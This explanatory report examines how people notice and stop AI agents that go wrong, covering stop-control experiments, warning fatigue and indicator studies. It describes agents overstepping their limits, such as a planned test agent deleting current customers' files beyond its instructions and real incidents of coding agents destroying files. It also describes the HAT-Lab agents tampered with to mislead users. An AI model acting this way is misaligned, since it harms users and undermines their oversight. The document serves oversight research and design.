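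If each person faces only one surprise, researchers can't calculate d′ for an individual. Nartker and colleagues treated a group's answers as if they came from one observer. In their largest experiment, 71% of people who were shown an unexpected shape said they had noticed something, and so did 7% of people who were shown nothing extra. This gives a d′ of 2.01 and a c of 0.45, so the group leaned towards answering "no". The method assumes that people apply roughly the same criterion, which they may not.

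A rate of 0% or 100% causes a different problem, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of requests refused and 0.5 to the number not refused, for both dangerous and harmless requests. If a group refuses all 20 dangerous requests and all 20 harmless ones, both rates become 20.5 ÷ 21, or 97.6%. Then d′ is zero, as it should be for people who refuse everything.

A high criterion can be reasonable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions among the things that shape how an overseer interprets a cue. Stopping an agent can set people's work back, so if it has no downside in the experiment, participants will probably stop the agent more readily than usual.

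### Testing a stop control

An approval request prompts people to respond, but they have to use a stop control on their own initiative. The test therefore needs an agent that goes wrong without asking for approval.

In one possible experiment, participants write a product description while an agent sorts customer files in a panel beside their text. The agent works through 20 steps and describes each in a short line. At a randomly chosen step between the 6th and 15th, it starts moving the files of current customers into a folder for deletion, although its instructions cover only former customers. The deletion goes through after 30 seconds. The files are actually copies made for the experiment.

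The researchers vary the design of the stop control and whether the introduction mentions it. The control is either plain (a small grey link at the edge of the panel) or prominent (a large labelled button beside the list of steps). The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of the four resulting groups. Telling people about a stop control could also hint that they will need it, so the introduction should describe it along with other functions such as undo and text size. The groups that don't hear about it should get an introduction of the same length.

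Some extra participants in each group see a run without a mistake, in which the agent moves only former customers' files to the folder. Stopping this run counts as a false alarm. If the prominent button leads to more stops in both kinds of run, it may only have made people more willing to press it.

The main outcome is the share of people who stop the wrong action before the 30 seconds are up. The researchers also want to know how long people take. An average would leave out people who never stop the agent, so it is better to report how many people in the whole group have stopped it by each second. Suppose 40 in 100 people stop it with the prominent button, after 14 seconds on average, and 20 in 100 do so with the plain link, after 9 seconds. The average is lower for the link, but perhaps only because the slower people never found it. By 10 seconds, 15 in 100 people might have stopped the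 agent with the button and 12 in 100 with the link.

The software should also log failed attempts to stop the agent, such as typing "stop" into the chat or pressing the button too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures in real incidents, distinguishes cases where people see the problem but have no time to prevent it from cases where they try to stop the agent and don't regain control. The experiment should count these separately, because a longer delay before the deletion could help in the first case, while the second needs a stop that works.

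Researchers can also learn from what happens after a successful stop. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines a "handback rate", the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more action. A low rate would suggest that people use the control to end the job rather than to correct it. The paper also measures how often people step in and how far into the run they do so. These measures don't show whether an intervention was justified, so the experiment needs a planted mistake.

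Comparing the groups helps show why people don't stop the agent. If people who know about the plain link use it and the others don't, the others probably didn't realise they could stop the agent. If hardly anyone uses even a prominent button they have heard about, they may not have noticed that anything was wrong. The questions afterwards can check this.

### How many people it takes

Each participant supplies a single yes or no, so a small improvement is hard to detect. Suppose 14% of people would stop the agent with the plain link, which is about the share of Anthropic's testers who refused the dangerous request, and 20% would with the prominent button. A standard formula for the number of people in each group is

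n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means that if the controls worked equally well, about 1 in 20 experiments would still find a significant difference. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means that if the true rates are 14% and 20%, about four in five experiments will detect the difference. Putting in the numbers gives

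n = 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1600) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 610

The comparison therefore takes about 1,220 people, not counting those who see the run without a mistake. With only 100 people in each group, the experiment would detect the difference about one time in five, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that prominence doesn't matter. A large effect can be detected with far fewer people. If the button raised the rate from 14% to 40%, about 42 in each group would be enough.

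The four-group design needs roughly 305 people in each group if the researchers only want to compare everyone who had the button with everyone who had the link. Testing whether telling people about the control changes the button's benefit by six points would take about four times as many people, or nearly 4,900 in total. Giving each person several planted mistakes would reduce the number of people needed, but only the first mistake would be a surprise.

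### Stakes, pay and guessing the purpose

In most experiments, participants have little to lose. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if the stakes were high. Low stakes would make people look less careful than they are with their own work. But participants may also be more alert than usual, as the pilots in the simulator studies may have been, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

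Researchers can give participants a reason to protect the files by paying a bonus that shrinks if the agent damages them. But a large penalty can also make participants expect damage. A fixed fee can distort behaviour too, because it gives people an incentive to finish quickly. Participants who see the agent do something wrong may also assume that it is part of the study or that the researchers will deal with it. Researchers should ask everyone who didn't stop the agent why they didn't.

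Paid participants may also differ from the people who would use the system. This might not matter much for noticing. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, 171 people monitored CCTV footage in which something unexpected happened, and about two thirds failed to report it, whether they were experienced operators or novices. Experience seems to matter more for judging what an agent has done. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. These groups are tiny, but testing a coding agent's warnings only on people who can't read code would be risky.

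*Demand effects* arise when participants act as they think the researchers want. They may refuse more requests if they guess that the study is about safety, or approve more if they think it is about speed. Researchers can ask them before the debriefing what they thought the study was about. Excluding everyone who guessed correctly would make the signal look worse than it is, because noticing the planted event helps people guess the purpose, so many of those excluded would be people who noticed it. It is fairer to ask participants when they became suspicious and report the results with and without those who suspected something before the event.

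### Deceiving participants

People normally consent to a study after learning what it involves, but a planted-event study withholds an important part. The webcam experiment also recorded people who hadn't knowingly agreed to be filmed, so Portnoff and colleagues asked for consent again after the debriefing. Four of the 98 participants refused, and the researchers left their recordings out of the analysis.

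Deception is easier to justify when researchers need it to answer the question and participants are not harmed. The dangerous command should never run, and an ethics board should review the plan, as one did for Li and colleagues' study of deceptive agents. Researchers can also say in the consent form that they will explain some details only at the end, so participants know they haven't been told everything.

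In the debriefing, researchers should tell participants what was hidden from them and why, and let them withdraw their data. They should also mention that many people miss such events, because someone who has just let an agent delete a customer's files may feel foolish. Debriefed participants can tell others what was hidden, so a company that tests its own staff should run the sessions close together or ask people not to discuss the study until everyone has taken part.

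## Do indicators that stay on screen get noticed, or must a signal interrupt?

A status label or a small light can stay on all day without interrupting or annoying anyone, but it helps only if people look at it. Studies of browsers, laptops and phones suggest that people often don't.

### The missing padlock

Web browsers used to show a small padlock when a page used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between the browser and the website. People needed to check for it before typing a password, because a missing padlock could mean an attacker was intercepting the connection.

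Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether people respond when security indicators disappear or a warning appears. They asked 67 customers of one bank to log in and look up harmless details, such as whether the date of their last statement was odd or even. During three of the logins, the researchers altered what the browser displayed, although the connection to the bank stayed secure. First they removed the padlock and the "https" in the address bar. At the next login, they also removed a picture that the customer had chosen earlier, which the bank displayed above the password box to show that the site was genuine, and put an upgrade notice in its place. At the last login, they replaced the password page with a full-page warning that recommended closing the site but let people continue.

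Of the 67 customers, 28 used their own accounts. The other 39 played the role of a doctor with a test account, so they risked nothing of their own. The table shows how many entered the password anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers left out people whose response they couldn't confirm.

| What the browser displayed | Own account | Playing a role | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 | 63 of 63 |
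| No chosen picture either | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 | 58 of 60 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 | 30 of 57 |

Nobody withheld a password when the padlock disappeared, and nobody mentioned that it was missing on the form that asked about difficulties with the task. Not knowing about the HTTPS indicators can't fully explain this, because three people mentioned them later, while explaining how they had reacted to something else. Only 27 people used their own accounts, so the true share who would withhold a password could be as high as about one in ten, which would still be a poor result for a safeguard.

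Schechter and colleagues caution that they can't compare the three changes with each other, because everyone saw them in the same order. The last row therefore doesn't establish that an interruption works where an indicator fails. By the time the warning appeared, people had already seen two odd things. The warning also described the danger explicitly, and few people had seen one like it, because that version of the browser hadn't been released yet. Any of these could have made people more careful. Even so, more than a third of those using their own accounts carried on despite the warning.

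People who used their own accounts behaved more securely overall than those who played a role, which supports the concern that low stakes make participants look less careful than they are. Half of the role-players had read that the doctor was worried about his password, but this didn't make them more careful.

andrewpatrick.ca's *Commentary on new usable security research* argues that the study overestimates how often people ignore such indicators in real life, because it neglects the psychology of taking part in research. There is something to this. The participants were in a university building and were getting $25, and Schechter and colleagues acknowledge that they may have felt safe or obliged to finish. On the other hand, someone at home with a bill to pay may be even keener to log in. The bias would also have to be very large to account for 63 out of 63.

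The padlock was also an unusually hard signal to use because its absence was the warning. A missing icon doesn't flicker or move, so people notice it only if they remember to check.

### Why Google retired the padlock

Google announced in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, May 2023) that its Chrome browser would replace the padlock with a "tune" icon on desktop starting that September. The icon opens the site's settings.

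One reason was that HTTPS had become normal. Chrome Unboxed quotes Google as calling the padlock "a remnant of an era where HTTPS was uncommon". Once almost every page had a padlock, seeing one gave people hardly any new information.

Many people also misunderstood the padlock. According to Winaero's *Google Chrome replaces the "Lock" icon in the address bar*, Google found that only 11% of users knew what the padlock meant, and it led people to believe that the website itself was safe. A fraudulent website can also have an encrypted connection, so the padlock could do harm even when people noticed it.

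TechSpot points out that Chrome still alerts people when a connection is not secure. It no longer marks secure connections, which makes sense if people rarely check an icon that almost never changes.

The same reasoning applies to coding agents. Because auto mode is Claude Code's default, many users will see "auto mode on" nearly all the time. A label that stood out only when the mode differed from the user's usual one might be more useful. But Google's decision isn't experimental evidence for this, and the 11% figure measures understanding rather than noticing.

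### Lights and dots that show recording

In Portnoff and colleagues' first experiment, only about half of the people working at a laptop looked towards the webcam while its light was on, even though a light that comes on when something happens should be easier to notice than a missing padlock.

Of the 46 people who looked at the camera during the computer task, 33 looked immediately and the rest looked within four seconds, although the light stayed on for ten. People seem to have noticed the light because it came on, and leaving it on seems to have added little. But ten seconds is short, and more people might have noticed the light if it had stayed on for an hour.

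Portnoff and colleagues then tried a more conspicuous signal. When the webcam started recording, a see-through red camera symbol filled the screen and blinked three times. After three seconds it shrank into the top right corner, where it blinked for another seven seconds. They recruited 81 new people, who watched a video and then did a short test on paper beside the laptop. They randomly assigned 37 of them to see only the usual light and 44 to see both the light and the symbol.

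| Response | Light only | Light and symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the signal unprompted, during the video | 16% | 66% |
| Picked it from a list, during the video | 41% | 93% |
| Picked "the webcam began recording", during the video | 38% | 25% |
| Picked the signal from a list, during the paper test | 5% | 59% |
| Picked "the webcam began recording", during the paper test | 5% | 18% |

The symbol made people much more likely to notice, even when they were looking at a sheet of paper. Everyone did the paper test second, though, so some of them may have been watching for it by then. The video stayed visible underneath the symbol, and people didn't have to click to dismiss it. A signal can therefore get people's attention without requiring a response.

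The symbol differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. In an earlier small trial, the researchers had made the light blink once every two seconds, which didn't clearly help. They suspect a faster blink might have helped.

More than twice as many people noticed the symbol as noticed the light, but no more of them appeared to understand it. Some described red arrows or shapes flashing on the screen. During the video, 11 of 44 people with the symbol picked the statement that the webcam had begun recording, compared with 14 of 37 with only the light, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

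People who notice a signal can also explain it away. Portnoff and colleagues surveyed 492 webcam owners online, and 19 said that their webcam light had come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen of them attributed this to normal behaviour or human error, and the other had ransomware. Many of the 18 may have been right, but a light that comes on for harmless reasons makes it easy to assume the reason is harmless when it isn't.

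The coloured dot on Android phones is a similar signal. Guerra and colleagues tested it with four tasks. In two of them, an app ran the camera while people posted a tweet or the microphone while they looked for a song, with no obvious reason for either. In the other two, people took a photo or made a call.

Across the four tasks, the dot had a very small, statistically insignificant effect on whether people knew that the app had used the camera or microphone. Guerra and colleagues then designed a version that was easier to see and made clearer what the app was doing. In a second experiment, the 38 participants were significantly more aware with this version than with the standard dot. Because the researchers improved visibility and clarity together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

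Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *I'm trying not to get hacked*, studied how seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities dealt with security and privacy notifications. How participants interpreted a notification depended partly on their task and the surrounding interface. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is in any population, but it suggests that people may still misunderstand a symbol in use that seems clear on its own.

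### Three warnings about a compromised agent

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning in HAT-Lab, a test platform they built to see whether people notice when an AI agent acts against them. Its nine tasks include writing cover letters, choosing a job candidate, planning a trip and answering email. In every task, the researchers had tampered with the agent so that it would mislead or harm the user. They recruited 303 participants online, and each did three tasks in a session of about 40 minutes.

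Each person received one kind of warning:

- A *one-time notice* appeared at the start, much like a cookie banner.
- A *reminder*, made up of a small icon and a short warning, appeared beside every answer from the agent.
- An *interrupting alert* opened when the agent produced something suspicious, and people had to acknowledge it before they could continue.

Only 24% of people noticed the one-time notice. One participant, an IT professional, said they had been too focused on solving problems to notice any alerts, which sounds much like attentional tunnelling in pilots. The rate at which people sensed that something was wrong was 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert.

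Li and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that interruption is essential. The alert did 16.4 percentage points better than the notice, but the reminder, which didn't interrupt anyone, did 11.4 points better than the notice. The 5-point gap between the reminder and the alert is small. If the rates are shares of 180 tasks in each group, as they appear to be, people sensed something in 36 tasks with the reminder and 45 with the alert. If the two warnings worked equally well, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. This calculation probably understates the role of chance, because it treats each person's three tasks as unrelated.

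The reminder also had advantages over a padlock or a phone dot. It was right beside the text people were about to read, so looking at it took almost no effort. It used words as well as an icon, and a new reminder appeared with each answer. A label that sits unchanged at the bottom of a window might do much worse, though designers would probably call both persistent.

### Why the alert worked better for some tasks

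The alert helped much more with some tasks than with others:

| Task | Sensed a problem with the notice | Sensed a problem with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Travel planning | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. An alert can make someone stop and look at the agent's output, but they still have to find the error. They can reread a one-page cover letter and see whether anything looks odd. In a travel plan, the figures may all look reasonable, and the only way to find the wrong one is to look up prices elsewhere. Someone who wants to finish the task may glance at the plan, see nothing strange and continue.

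This explanation is plausible, and how the tasks were grouped gives it some support. One group of participants did both the cover letter and travel tasks, and another did both the web search and email tasks, so the gaps can't be due to more careful people getting the easier tasks. But the alert results appear to rest on only about 20 people per task, so 40% is about 8 people and 15% is about 3. The planted problems may also have differed in how strange they looked, regardless of how hard they were to check.

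If Li and colleagues are right, an alert should include whatever people need to judge the output. For a travel plan, it might show the agent's price next to the one on the operator's own website, so the user could compare them without leaving the page.

People may miss a problem even when they know a task is risky. Participants rated the problem in the medical task as the most severe of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet they sensed it only 7.3% of the time. Li and colleagues interpret this as a gap between awareness and action. However, in their sample questionnaire, which is for the cover letter task, people learn about the manipulation just before they rate its severity. If the medical questionnaire used the same order, the rating reflects what people thought after learning about the problem rather than during the task.

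### When a warning makes people trust the agent more

Many participants who missed the problem said they trusted AI systems more afterwards, and the increase was greater among those who had received reminders or alerts. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warnings as evidence that the system was carefully designed.

Someone who checks the output after an alert and finds nothing wrong may decide that the output is fine and that the system will warn them of problems. The next time no alert appears, they have a reason not to check. The alert would then have increased their reliance, meaning their trust that all is well when there is no alert, without making them better at catching mistakes.

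An indicator of safety can lead people to ignore a warning, as also happened in the bank study. One participant entered his password despite the full-page warning after he saw the right picture above the password box. Several companies had told customers that the picture meant it was safe to log in, although attackers could copy it.

Among people who received the alert, those who had missed the problem rated the experience as more pleasant (an average of 4.59 out of 5) than those who had sensed it (3.96). Li and colleagues take the group's high ratings as a sign that users value a well-designed interruption. But a company that relied on satisfaction surveys might keep an alert because it reassures users, even though it has failed to protect them.

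None of this proves that the warnings caused people to miss anything. The researchers randomly assigned the type of warning, but they couldn't assign who would notice the problem. People who already trusted the agent may have checked less and also enjoyed the experience more.

### How much weight HAT-Lab can bear

HAT-Lab tests people on agents in realistic tasks, which none of the older studies do, but several things make its percentages hard to interpret.

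The rates come from participants' own reports and include those who answered "unsure". Someone who has just seen a string of warnings might well answer "unsure" without having spotted anything. Every task contained a problem, so there is no false-alarm rate to show whether the reminder and the alert made people better at spotting problems or only more willing to express doubt.

The paper also reports 2.7% for the notice and 17.2% for the alert, which seem to be the rates at which people correctly explained what was wrong. If so, greater doubt alone would not easily account for the increase, and more than four in five problems still went unexplained with the alert.

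A more basic problem is that the alert gave people information that the reminder didn't. The alert appeared when the output was suspicious, so people knew when to check, while the reminder came with every answer. To separate the effect of interrupting from the effect of this information, researchers would need two more conditions: a quiet mark beside suspicious answers only, and a blocking dialog that opens at random. If the quiet mark worked as well as the alert, designers could leave out the interruption. A real system would also have to detect suspicious output first, and would sometimes miss it.

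The group sizes don't match either. The method description lists 101 people in the notice group, 103 in the reminder group and 99 in the alert group, while the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, but they can't both be right, and random assignment to three equal groups would almost never produce the second set. If the notice group of 183 came from a separate round of recruitment, its members may have differed from the others in ways that affect the comparison.

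The percentages fit the second set if they are shares of tasks. With three tasks each, 183 people did 549 tasks, and 47 of those is 8.6%. No whole number of people out of 183 or 101 gives 8.6%. According to the paper's abstract, only 8.6% of *participants* perceived the attacks, but in another table 85 of the 303 participants (28%) sensed a problem. More people therefore noticed something than the abstract suggests, though most still went through all three tasks without suspecting anything.

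Finally, these rates are about what people noticed, not what they did. Someone who found an answer questionable may still have accepted it.

### What an indicator can and can't do

An indicator that stays on screen can help someone who already has a question. A user who comes back from lunch can check the status bar to see whether the agent may delete files without asking. A small label in a fixed place is enough for this, as long as it is accurate and the user knows what it means. Interrupting them every few minutes with the same information would be silly.

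An indicator can't make users wonder whether something is wrong. The bank customers could have seen that the padlock was missing if they had looked, but nothing prompted them to. Designers also can't count on users who describe themselves as careful to notice problems. In one of Li and colleagues' analyses, people who said they often double-checked AI output sensed a problem 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those who said they did so less often.

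When something changes that the user needs to know about, the system has to draw their attention at that moment, though not necessarily by blocking their work. Portnoff and colleagues' red symbol was large when the recording began and then shrank into the corner, where anyone who looked later could still see it. An agent could announce a switch to auto mode in the same way, with a large message that turns into the usual label after a few seconds. The message would need to be in plain words, because many people saw the red symbol and didn't know what it was.

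A user who has left the room may still miss a brief message. Before an action that can't be undone, the agent should stop and wait for an answer. But blocking people's work for every message would soon teach them to click without reading, so designers have to save such interruptions for the cases that need them.

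## Why do repeated prompts lose their effect?

Psychologists distinguish several reasons why a person who has approved 200 harmless requests may approve a dangerous one. They may click without reading because the box looks the same as always (habituation). They may read it and assume it is another false alarm (the cry-wolf effect). Or they may look for something wrong but give up too soon because they have rarely found anything (the low-prevalence effect). Although people often call all three "fatigue", they have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

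### Habituation

*Habituation* is a weakening response to something repeated without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a common theory of how it works. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. They automatically compare each later warning with that model, and if the two match, they pay less attention. Because the comparison is unconscious, people can habituate to a warning while still believing that it matters.

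Repeated prompts lose their effect quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. This habituation may also carry over from one program to another, according to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023). A new agent's first approval request could therefore look familiar to someone who has spent years dismissing similar boxes.

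Researchers have sometimes blamed habituation without measuring it. Vance and colleagues note that later studies cited the bank experiment by Schechter and colleagues as evidence of habituation, although few of the customers had seen a full-page warning like that before. To show habituation, researchers need to follow the same people as they see a warning repeatedly.

Vance and colleagues did this in two experiments. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each, and rated how serious the warnings were. They saw 20 of the warnings four times a day in the same form, and another 20 four times a day with a different look each time, such as a red background or a jiggling box. The images also included ordinary software screens, 20 of them new each day. The new screens helped the researchers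 distinguish habituation from tiredness, because a tired person should respond less to everything.

Brain responses to the warnings weakened within each day and over the week. People also looked less thoroughly. Their eyes paused on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Their attention only partly recovered overnight. Attention declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

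The brain scans don't show whether people would obey a warning, and nobody sees hundreds of security warnings a day in normal life, so for the second experiment the researchers built an app store. They asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students never to install an app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and tested them on this list. They also pretended to have no connection with the store so that the risk would seem real.

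The 102 students in the analysis each saw about five permission warnings per weekday, and roughly a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission. The researchers randomly assigned 55 of the students to a warning that always looked the same and 47 to one that kept changing. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at first. After three weeks, the students with the unchanging warning rejected 55%, and those with the changing warning rejected 76%.

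Habituation may not explain the whole decline. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning suffered no harm and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. They may also have grown bored with the task. But both effects could have occurred in either group, so the 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence that the familiar appearance itself made people less careful.

### How long do changing warnings help?

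The changing warning slowed the decline without stopping it. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each further warning multiplied the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 0.973 if the warning always looked the same and 0.988 if it changed. Leaving aside the overnight recovery, the number of warnings it takes for the odds to halve is

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.973) ≈ 25 for the unchanging warning

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.988) ≈ 57 for the changing one

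At five warnings a day, a person would take more than two working weeks to see 57 warnings. Someone using a coding agent might answer that many requests in an afternoon. We can't predict from this how fast that person would habituate, because shell commands differ from lists of app permissions and people recover between days. But a benefit that lasted three weeks in the app store could wear off much sooner when prompts are frequent.

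The researchers also tried to keep the warning fresh by making 16 versions, half of them animated, and introducing a new set of four every four days. The experiment does not show whether people would tire of the variations after several months.

Designers can also require an action that is hard to do without looking. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) in which a warning's buttons appeared in a random order each time. In risky situations, people ignored this warning less often than conventional ones. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón attributed the difference to less habituation, but they didn't measure habituation directly.

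A second confirmation click probably adds less protection than the first, because people can make it a habit too. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied how people responded to security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Bypassing Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, but 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. The browsers differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that an extra click is useless. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when the warning appears and then click whatever is needed to carry it out.

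Changing a warning's appearance can get people to look at it again, but they may reasonably assume it is a false alarm if the last 50 were.

### Learning from false alarms

People who respond to an alarm and find no danger learn to take it less seriously. This is the *cry-wolf effect*, which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied. Unlike habituation, it depends on what happens after the alarm. A weekly fire alarm would lose its effect much faster if there were never a fire than if there were one every time.

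As with Anthropic's classifier, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose an alarm goes off in 95% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones, and one case in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 cases, this gives

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

When the alarm goes off, the chance that there is a danger is

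95 ÷ 5,090 ≈ 1.9%

About 98% of the alarms a person responds to will be false if they respond to every one. Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help, because even if it caught all 100 dangers, only 2.0% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise the share of correct alarms to 16%.

Bliss and colleagues found that people's response rates tend to match an alarm's reliability, so they respond to about half the alarms if about half are real. This seems sensible but is often a bad strategy. If an alarm is right 75% of the time and people can't tell which alarms are real, responding to every one gives the right response 75% of the time. Responding to a random 75% of them gives

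0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

and also misses a quarter of the real dangers. With the alarm from the table, someone who responded to a random 1.9% of the alarms would act on only about 2 of the 95 dangers it detected. In practice, people would do better than this if the prompt gave them some way to tell the real alarms from the false ones.

Most approval requests are not alarms in this sense. A coding agent in manual mode requests approval for certain kinds of commands, whether or not anything suggests that the particular command is dangerous. But to a user who has to stop and answer, an unnecessary request probably feels much like a false alarm.

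### Can it be reasonable to click without reading?

If dangerous prompts are rare enough, reading them all may cost more than it saves. Suppose one prompt in 200 is dangerous and each takes 30 seconds to read properly. A user would then spend

200 × 30 seconds = 100 minutes

reading for each danger they met. If the damage would have taken 20 minutes to repair, they would have saved 80 minutes by clicking through everything and fixing the problem afterwards.

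The weakness in this argument is that losses vary enormously. Suppose that 99 dangers in 100 cost 20 minutes to repair and the other one destroys 500 hours of work. The average loss per danger is then

(99 × 20 minutes + 1 × 30,000 minutes) ÷ 100 ≈ 320 minutes

so it would be worth spending 100 minutes to avoid each danger. But most users wouldn't discover this from experience. They could meet dozens of dangers that cost 20 minutes each and conclude, quite sensibly from what they had seen, that reading the prompts was a waste of time.

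*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among cases where it was known whether the harm could be undone, 31% were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss. The real share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about a lost drive than about a file they restored in a minute. The losses can also fall on people who never saw the prompt, such as colleagues whose shared files the agent deletes. In those cases, a user who considers only their own time will spend too little of it reading prompts.

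But reading a prompt doesn't always reveal the danger. Zhong and colleagues describe a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. They identified uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 of the 290 reports. If careful reading caught only half the dangers, the average loss in the earlier example would have to exceed 200 minutes to justify the time spent reading.

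Users also don't have to treat every prompt alike. If someone glanced at 180 routine requests for two seconds each and read the other 20 for 30 seconds each, they would finish in 16 minutes. Reading all 200 for 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes. This works only if any dangerous request is among the 20, which is hard to guarantee because a harmless-looking command can hide harmful code.

### Missing what is rare

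Even people who are trying to find a danger miss it more often when it is rare. This *low-prevalence effect* occurs in tasks such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. The searchers have no alarm to distrust, and every bag looks different, so false alarms and a familiar appearance would not easily explain the effect.

The best-known experiment is in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). People missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. They missed more because they had come to expect to find nothing, not because the targets were harder to see.

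The effect was larger still in a game where players searched for common and rare illegal items at the same time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Users of a coding agent could similarly be quick to spot a kind of mistake they see often but overlook one they have never seen.

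Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common. The special set may also have made the specialists more alert, so rarity may not account for the whole difference. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards, and calls the effect "particularly stubborn".

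Part of the problem seems to be that people become less willing to say they have found something, which signal detection theory describes as a rise in their criterion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a set of experiments that fit this explanation. Wolfe and other researchers tried seven ways to help people find more rare targets, including making them slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was interrupting the ordinary searches with bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. People then also raised more false alarms, as they would if the bursts had mainly lowered their criterion.

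An agent could do something similar by occasionally showing users fake dangerous requests and then telling them whether they caught each one. Users might catch more real dangers, but they would probably also refuse more harmless requests, and the fake ones would take up time. Judging by the experiments, making people wait five seconds before clicking "yes" might not help at all.

It is unclear how closely reviewing an approval request resembles searching an X-ray. A short command such as `rm -rf ~` needs no searching, and someone who reads it and knows what it does will see the danger. The comparison fits better when a user checks a long script with one harmful line, or skims 40 requests in a row looking for the odd one out.

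### When people heed warnings

Even so, people do not inevitably ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that ordinary Firefox and Chrome users saw in mid-2013. The table shows how often people continued to the website anyway.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7% | 23% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9% | 18% |
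| The browser can't verify the site's security certificate | 33% | 70% |

People obeyed most of the warnings in five of the six cases, so claims that everyone ignores them are too pessimistic, at least for these browsers. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them. Some laboratory studies of older browsers did find rates that high, but in one follow-up, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they either felt safe or wanted to finish the task.

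In both browsers, people ignored certificate warnings much more often than the other kinds, as we would expect from the cry-wolf effect. The list of dangerous sites that both browsers used had very few errors, whereas certificate warnings often appeared because a website's owner had set something up incorrectly. Akhawe and Felt cite an earlier finding that a fifth of the thousand most popular sites with certificates triggered false warnings. However, the warnings also differed in wording and in how serious the threat sounded.

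The gap of 37 percentage points between the two browsers' certificate warnings is harder to explain. Firefox's warning showed a picture of a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title, which probably helped. But Akhawe and Felt doubt that appearance was the main reason, because the browsers' other warnings also looked different and the gaps between them were much smaller. They estimate that up to 15 points of the gap could be due to Chrome not letting people bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal. Their study left out those warnings, and people might have obeyed most of them.

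Firefox also remembered people's decisions by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another such site nine times. Firefox shows them two warnings and they ignore one, a rate of 50%. Chrome shows them ten and they ignore nine, a rate of 90%, even though they made the same choices. Chrome's repeated warnings may also have made people pay less attention, but the study didn't test this separately.

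So the study supports the idea that design matters, if design includes when a warning appears and whether it comes back. It doesn't show that a better picture or brighter colour would have lowered Chrome's rate to Firefox's.

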